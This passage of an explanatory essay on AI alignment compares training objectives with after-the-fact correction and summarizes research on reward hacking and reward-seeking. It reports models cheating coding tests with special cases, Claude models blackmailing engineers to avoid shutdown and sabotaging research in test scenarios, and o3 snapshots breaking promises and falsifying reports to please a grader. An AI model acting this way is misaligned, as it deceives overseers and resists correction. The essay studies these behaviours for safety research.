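Both models then received identical fine-tuning and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The ordinary model still made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the aligned documents. Training on the documents lowered average capability test scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only in the last 1 percent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, and is much cheaper for a developer who already has a base model.

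The comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite fair because, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, the fine-tuning data mainly covered misuse and toxic text, while the documents covered the deception and power-seeking that the scenarios tested. Fine-tuning on matching examples might have closed much of the gap. The models also only picked between two written options.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that later training can easily undo such effects. In midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they gave a model with about 110 billion parameters 190 million tokens of documents about an invented shipping charter, which sets out how AI dispatchers should share work fairly between crews. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest one. When the charter's choice and the cheapest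 one later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

Replacing just 164 of those examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 percent. The model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. (Whether trained models adopt their objective is a separate question.)

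The effect of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that fine-tuning left out. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five of the charter's seven rules, it followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the charter documents. In a smaller model, replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, without written reasoning, cut the benefit of midtraining from 34 percentage points to 8. Most of these results come from single training runs in an artificial game, but they suggest that a developer who trains preferences in early also has to check every later stage of training for examples that conflict with them.

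## What an objective can express and what training instils

Ex ante alignment assumes that a model's training loss should equal the human's utility. For a hospital with two actions and two conditions, a designer can write that utility as four numbers. This assumption is harder to apply to a system that writes code or gives advice, and some philosophers and AI safety researchers think it is wrong even in principle. Several of their objections also count against ex post correction.

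### A perfect optimizer of the loss

AI safety researchers often divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a loss that describes what people want, and inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained model to pursue what the loss describes. (These terms are unrelated to Autor and colleagues' internal and external alignment.)

In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed a way to judge a loss separately from the training process. He called a loss "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that would perform perfectly on it, given unlimited data, would be trying to do what we want.

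A loss built from the hospital's own costs passes this test if those costs are right, because a model that minimizes it treats exactly the patients the hospital would want to treat. But a loss can pass without equaling the utility. A perfect optimizer of log loss outputs the true posterior, and applying a 1 percent threshold to it leads to the same treatments. The test therefore doesn't distinguish training on utility from training on a strictly proper loss. It also doesn't cover limited data, which is what the dispute over class weights is about.

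The test is more useful for detecting a wrong target. Suppose a hospital trains its network on diagnoses taken from radiologists' reports, and radiologists never report a certain faint kind of pneumonia. A perfect optimizer would predict the reports, so it would give these patients a probability near zero. Neither putting the factor of 99 in the loss nor lowering the threshold would help them, because the network would still be predicting what radiologists report rather than who has pneumonia.

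A correct objective can also take too many resources to use in training. *Reward Model Hacking as a Challenge for Reward Learning* describes a developer who has a perfect reward signal but can't consult it during training for this reason, and so trains a reward model to approximate it. The reward model is wrong in unusual cases, which leads to the same over-optimization that affects both RLHF and best-of-*n*.

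### Whose probabilities go with the utility

Even a correct utility function may not be enough. Demski (2018), in *Policy Alignment*, argues that a machine could know a person's utility function exactly, maximize its expected value, and still not do what the person wants. An expected value needs probabilities as well as utilities, and the machine would normally use its own. The two options are to choose the action *a* that maximizes

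machine's probabilities: Σ *P*ₘ(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*)

human's probabilities: Σ *P*ₕ(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*),

where *s* runs over the possible states of the world and *U* is the human's utility. Demski calls the first value learning and the second policy alignment. In the second, the human is judging the policy of taking action *a* whenever the machine has the information it now has.

In Demski's simplest example, the machine expects a plan to have many good consequences, the humans expect it to have many bad ones, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner carries out the plan because it looks good for human values, while a policy-aligned machine doesn't because the humans wouldn't want it to.

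The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose the network gives a patient a 0.5 percent chance of pneumonia, while the doctors, who have examined the patient, think the chance is 5 percent. The doctors all accept that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the network's probability gives an expected loss of 0.495 for sending the patient home and 0.995 for treatment. The doctors' probability gives 4.95 for sending the patient home and 0.95 for treatment. A machine that maximized the hospital's utility using the network's probability would send home a patient whom every doctor wanted to treat.

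Another of Demski's examples is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle from decision theory. Omega, a being that predicts behaviour reliably, tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Now suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The human doesn't know the digit, so the calculation is the same and the human wants the machine to pay. But the machine has the first million digits in memory, including this one, which means tails. Paying looks like a certain loss of $100, so the machine refuses. It might also try to stop the human from paying.

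Giving the machine less initial knowledge can cause the opposite problem. A machine that starts from a very broad set of possible worlds might make a trade that few humans would approve of, in which it serves alien values on Earth and beings in some more probable world serve human values there in return.

One commenter on the post objected that these machines are just bad at maximizing utility, arguing that a machine that had the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if its owner, who didn't have them, would disapprove. Demski replied that the owner will approve of a policy of acting on the machine's lottery predictions if they consider those predictions well calibrated, but not if they have good reason to think them unreliable. This is a good answer, and it applies to the hospital too, since doctors who had seen the network outperform them on such patients might want it to act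 on its own figure of 0.5 percent. Counterfactual mugging is less persuasive because, as Demski accepts, it works only on people who already think they should pay.

Demski also points out that choices alone can't separate beliefs from values, a result he credits to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. A doctor who treats every patient whose true probability of pneumonia is above 1 percent might have accurate beliefs and consider a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Or the doctor might consider it 9 times as bad and overestimate the odds of pneumonia by a factor of 11. Both explanations fit the same choices, so a machine that learned values by watching the doctor couldn't tell which values to copy. A policy-aligned machine wouldn't need to, because it only needs to know what the doctor would want done.

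An obvious worry is that human beliefs are often poor. Demski responds that people can trust a machine-learning algorithm more than themselves, and a policy-aligned machine can then use that algorithm's output. The machine must still work out which human beliefs are mere confusion, and it needs its own beliefs to predict what people would approve of.

Ex post correction doesn't settle whose probabilities to use, because a threshold on the network's output also relies on the network's probabilities. But it keeps those probabilities visible. A doctor who sees "0.5 percent" can disagree with the number, whereas a model trained on the consequences of decisions might output only "send home". Doctors may not improve on the number, though, since radiologists did badly at combining CheXpert's probabilities with their own.

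### Values that don't fit on one scale

So far we have assumed that the human has a utility function. A similar assumption in reinforcement learning is the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximizing a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the field's dogmas.

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang rejects the assumption behind such functions. Her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) argues that current methods try to fix AI systems after building them, and that this can't succeed because the underlying design gets human values wrong. She counts prompt engineering, data cleaning and RLHF among these after-the-fact guardrails. But RLHF is ex ante alignment, so her criticism covers both approaches.

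She sees two mistakes. One is to pursue a valuable goal through a measurable stand-in that doesn't involve values. Amazon wanted a program to find the best job candidates, but trained it to find people who resembled its past hires, most of whom were men. The program marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs. Another program, meant to find the sickest patients, predicted their medical costs instead. Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker, so the program missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified as high risk.

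The other mistake is to assume that two options must be equally good if neither is better. Suppose a hiring committee compares Arun, who is highly productive, with Bing, who is more creative and works better in a team, and finds neither better overall. If they were equally good, any small improvement in one would make him the better candidate. But the committee might learn that Arun is slightly more productive than it thought and still not consider him better than Bing.

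No utility function can represent the committee's preferences. A utility function gives each candidate one number, so if neither Arun nor Bing is better, their numbers must be equal. The improved Arun must have a higher number than the original Arun, and therefore a higher number than Bing, but the committee does not rank the improved Arun above Bing.

Chang says that such options are on a par: they are comparable, but neither is better or worse than the other, and they aren't equally good. She rejects the explanation many engineers would give, that information is missing, because people can find neither of two teas tastier even when they know everything relevant about how the teas taste to them. She also disagrees with those who would blame vague words, arguing that we could settle a vague case by stipulating a definition, but we shouldn't settle a child's foster placement that way.

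Chang's alternative design would judge options directly on values such as productivity and loyalty, using the considered judgements of reliable people. It could output "hard choice", and people would then decide. If they committed themselves to, say, productivity, the system would raise its weight just enough to put Arun ahead and use the new weight from then on. Predicting the committee's choice isn't enough, because in her view the act of committing gives one option its extra value. Such a system could never be fully autonomous in areas like hiring and sentencing.

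Much of this could be done by ex post correction. Suppose the hospital can't say whether a miss is 19 or 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Those ratios imply treatment thresholds of 5 and 1 percent predicted risk, so software could recommend treatment above 5 percent, recommend sending patients home below 1 percent, and refer everyone in between to a doctor. An ordinary model trained on log loss could supply the risk estimates. Chang would probably say that a range of ratios represents uncertainty about values rather than parity, but she considers using ranges of weights herself.

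Chang's point about stand-ins is more damaging to ex post correction, because no threshold on predicted medical costs can identify patients who are very ill but receive little care. It is less clear that the remedy is a new kind of AI that processes values. A model trained on a better measure of illness would help those patients. Expert judgements that someone is a "productive worker" can also have the same biases as past hiring decisions. Nobody has yet shown that her design works better, and she acknowledges that building it is very difficult.

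### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Even if a developer found an objective that expressed what people wanted, the principle would still assume that training a system on that objective makes the system pursue it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*.

His argument starts from how reinforcement learning works. In its simplest form, each update is

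change in parameters = step size × reward × slope of log π(output),

where π(output) is the probability that the model gives to the output it just produced. A positive reward makes that output more likely next time. The reward appears only as a multiplier on the update, and the model need not represent it at all. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts away some trash, training strengthens whatever processing led it to put the trash away. The result may be a robot that tidies up, with no tendency to press its own reward button. Evolution offers a comparison. It selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many children as possible.

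Turner concluded that "reward's proper role isn't to encode an objective, but a reinforcement schedule". In a later essay that year, he argued that a loss therefore needn't represent human values, because a loss that looks nothing like them might shape the model better than one that describes them perfectly. Autor and colleagues' results suggest the same for classifiers, since training with plain log loss served a 99-to-1 preference at least as well as weighted training did.

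### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

If training strengthens the processing behind an answer, rewarding only correct answers may not be enough. At Turner's suggestion, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this on coding problems in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Each problem came with several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by cheating with a special rule for the wrong one.

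GPT-4o-mini cheated 28 percent of the time when told to pass the tests even if this required special rules. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the final 146 by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers in two ways, either keeping the instruction to pass the tests or removing it, so that the model trained on the same honest answers to an innocent-looking request.

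On new problems of the same type, the version trained with the instruction cheated less than before. The version trained without it cheated significantly more, and nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way on only cheating answers. The likely cause is the reasoning before the honest code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases and 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them, so the model learned to reason about passing tests without being asked.

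Training on the answers without the instruction increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. All three models cheated more after this training than after training with the instruction.

The labels were perfect for the code but not for the reasoning, and a test on the code alone would show how much the reasoning mattered. A commenter also argued that the comparison with training on cheating answers was unfair, because that training kept the instruction and so taught the model to cheat mainly when told to. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

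Turner regards the result as a success for his view. Oliver Daniels, another commenter, replied that well before 2022 researchers had worried about models earning high reward for the wrong reasons. Turner answered that earning high reward is different from trying to maximize it, and that people often confuse the two. A third commenter pointed out that the experiment shows training reinforces written reasoning, which is easier to believe than Turner's claim about internal processing. An update favours whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that change could strengthen a different computation from the one that originally produced the text.

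Correcting the outputs after training would have worked fairly well in this experiment. The judge that removed cheating answers from the training data could have checked the finished model's answers instead, and few cheats would have reached a user, since the manual check found only two or three that the judge had missed. Using the same correct judgements to filter the training data made the model worse.

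### Good behaviour that doesn't carry over

Anthropic found a related problem in its Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained the model on different sets of example conversations.

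| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the AI refusing a temptation very similar to those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about ethics while it wrote the responses in the third row, then removed the instructions before training. The same technique increased cheating in GPT-4o-mini, but here they used it to instil good reasoning.

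However, training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. It mainly made the original tests less useful for detecting problems. Training on the advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only comments, matched the best result with about 28 times less data, and the resulting model also did best on an audit covering a wider range of behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

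An objective can therefore score every training example correctly and still not determine how the model behaves elsewhere. These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning on older models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some examples work so much better than others. But the results make it hard to argue that a correct loss is enough, since the refusals in the second row were also correct.

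### Models that side with the grader

Turner's argument shows that a model needn't adopt reward as its goal, but some models might. Such a model might aim for a high score from its grader, which is whatever scores its outputs, such as an automatic test or a reward model. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model behaves identically to one that aims at what the developers intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

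Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models had learned about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader rewards one behaviour while the developer's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

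rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it − rate when the developer wants it.

The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what users want. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might follow it assuming users want the same thing. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because models often recognize this as a test.

The models were snapshots from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its work without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

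| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

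Højmark and colleagues also looked at harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The rise was clear on short programming problems but smaller and less certain on two of the other sets, and the researchers don't know why.

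To check the method, they trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method identified that party. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, but only 15 for the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2.

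This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model responsive to what it has learned about its grader. It doesn't refute Turner, who denied only that reward automatically becomes the goal. It also doesn't show what the model's motive is. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself.

A better objective would not necessarily solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues explain in a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model pursuing a perfect grader's approval could still go wrong where no grader was present.

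### When training favours reward-seeking

Several groups are trying to predict when this tendency to reason about reward will emerge. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes it more likely, and that with enough diversity it becomes dominant even if it is rare at first. A simple case shows how this could happen. If a developer divides training equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets reinforced in at most 1 percent of the updates, while a habit of working out what the grader checks could get reinforced in all of them.

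Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues point out that most arguments about how traits spread are still qualitative. Measurements made with the framework could help test whether variety favours reward-seeking.

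If variety does favour reward-seeking, that is a problem for developers, because Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behaviour on their tests. Variety may help a model learn both good general habits and how to please graders. Which of these the model ends up learning could depend on its starting point. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it finally learns. That gives developers a reason to instil good habits before reinforcement learning begins. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of early training on documents about Claude's values persisted through reinforcement learning.

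### Selecting outputs from a model that seeks reward

Ex post correction avoids some of these problems when the model is a pure predictor. A network that maps X-rays to probabilities has no information about who will apply a threshold or what the threshold will be, so it can't adapt its outputs to the hospital's preferences. The hospital only has to worry about whether the probabilities are accurate and whether it has weighted each kind of error correctly.

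Language models trained with reinforcement learning, however, can learn to side with the grader even without safety training, as the o3 snapshots did. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader too. So if a developer kept human preferences out of training, used reinforcement learning only to improve the model's coding, and then chose among its outputs with a reward model, those outputs might be written to pass the selection. Drawing more of them wouldn't help if all were written to look good.

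The selector also has to generalize. Kutasov and colleagues used an existing model of human preferences to filter their training examples, and this worked even less well than removing examples of misbehaviour, probably because the model was a poor judge of how an AI should act in such dilemmas. It would also have judged finished outputs poorly, and a developer can replace a bad selector only after noticing that it is wrong.
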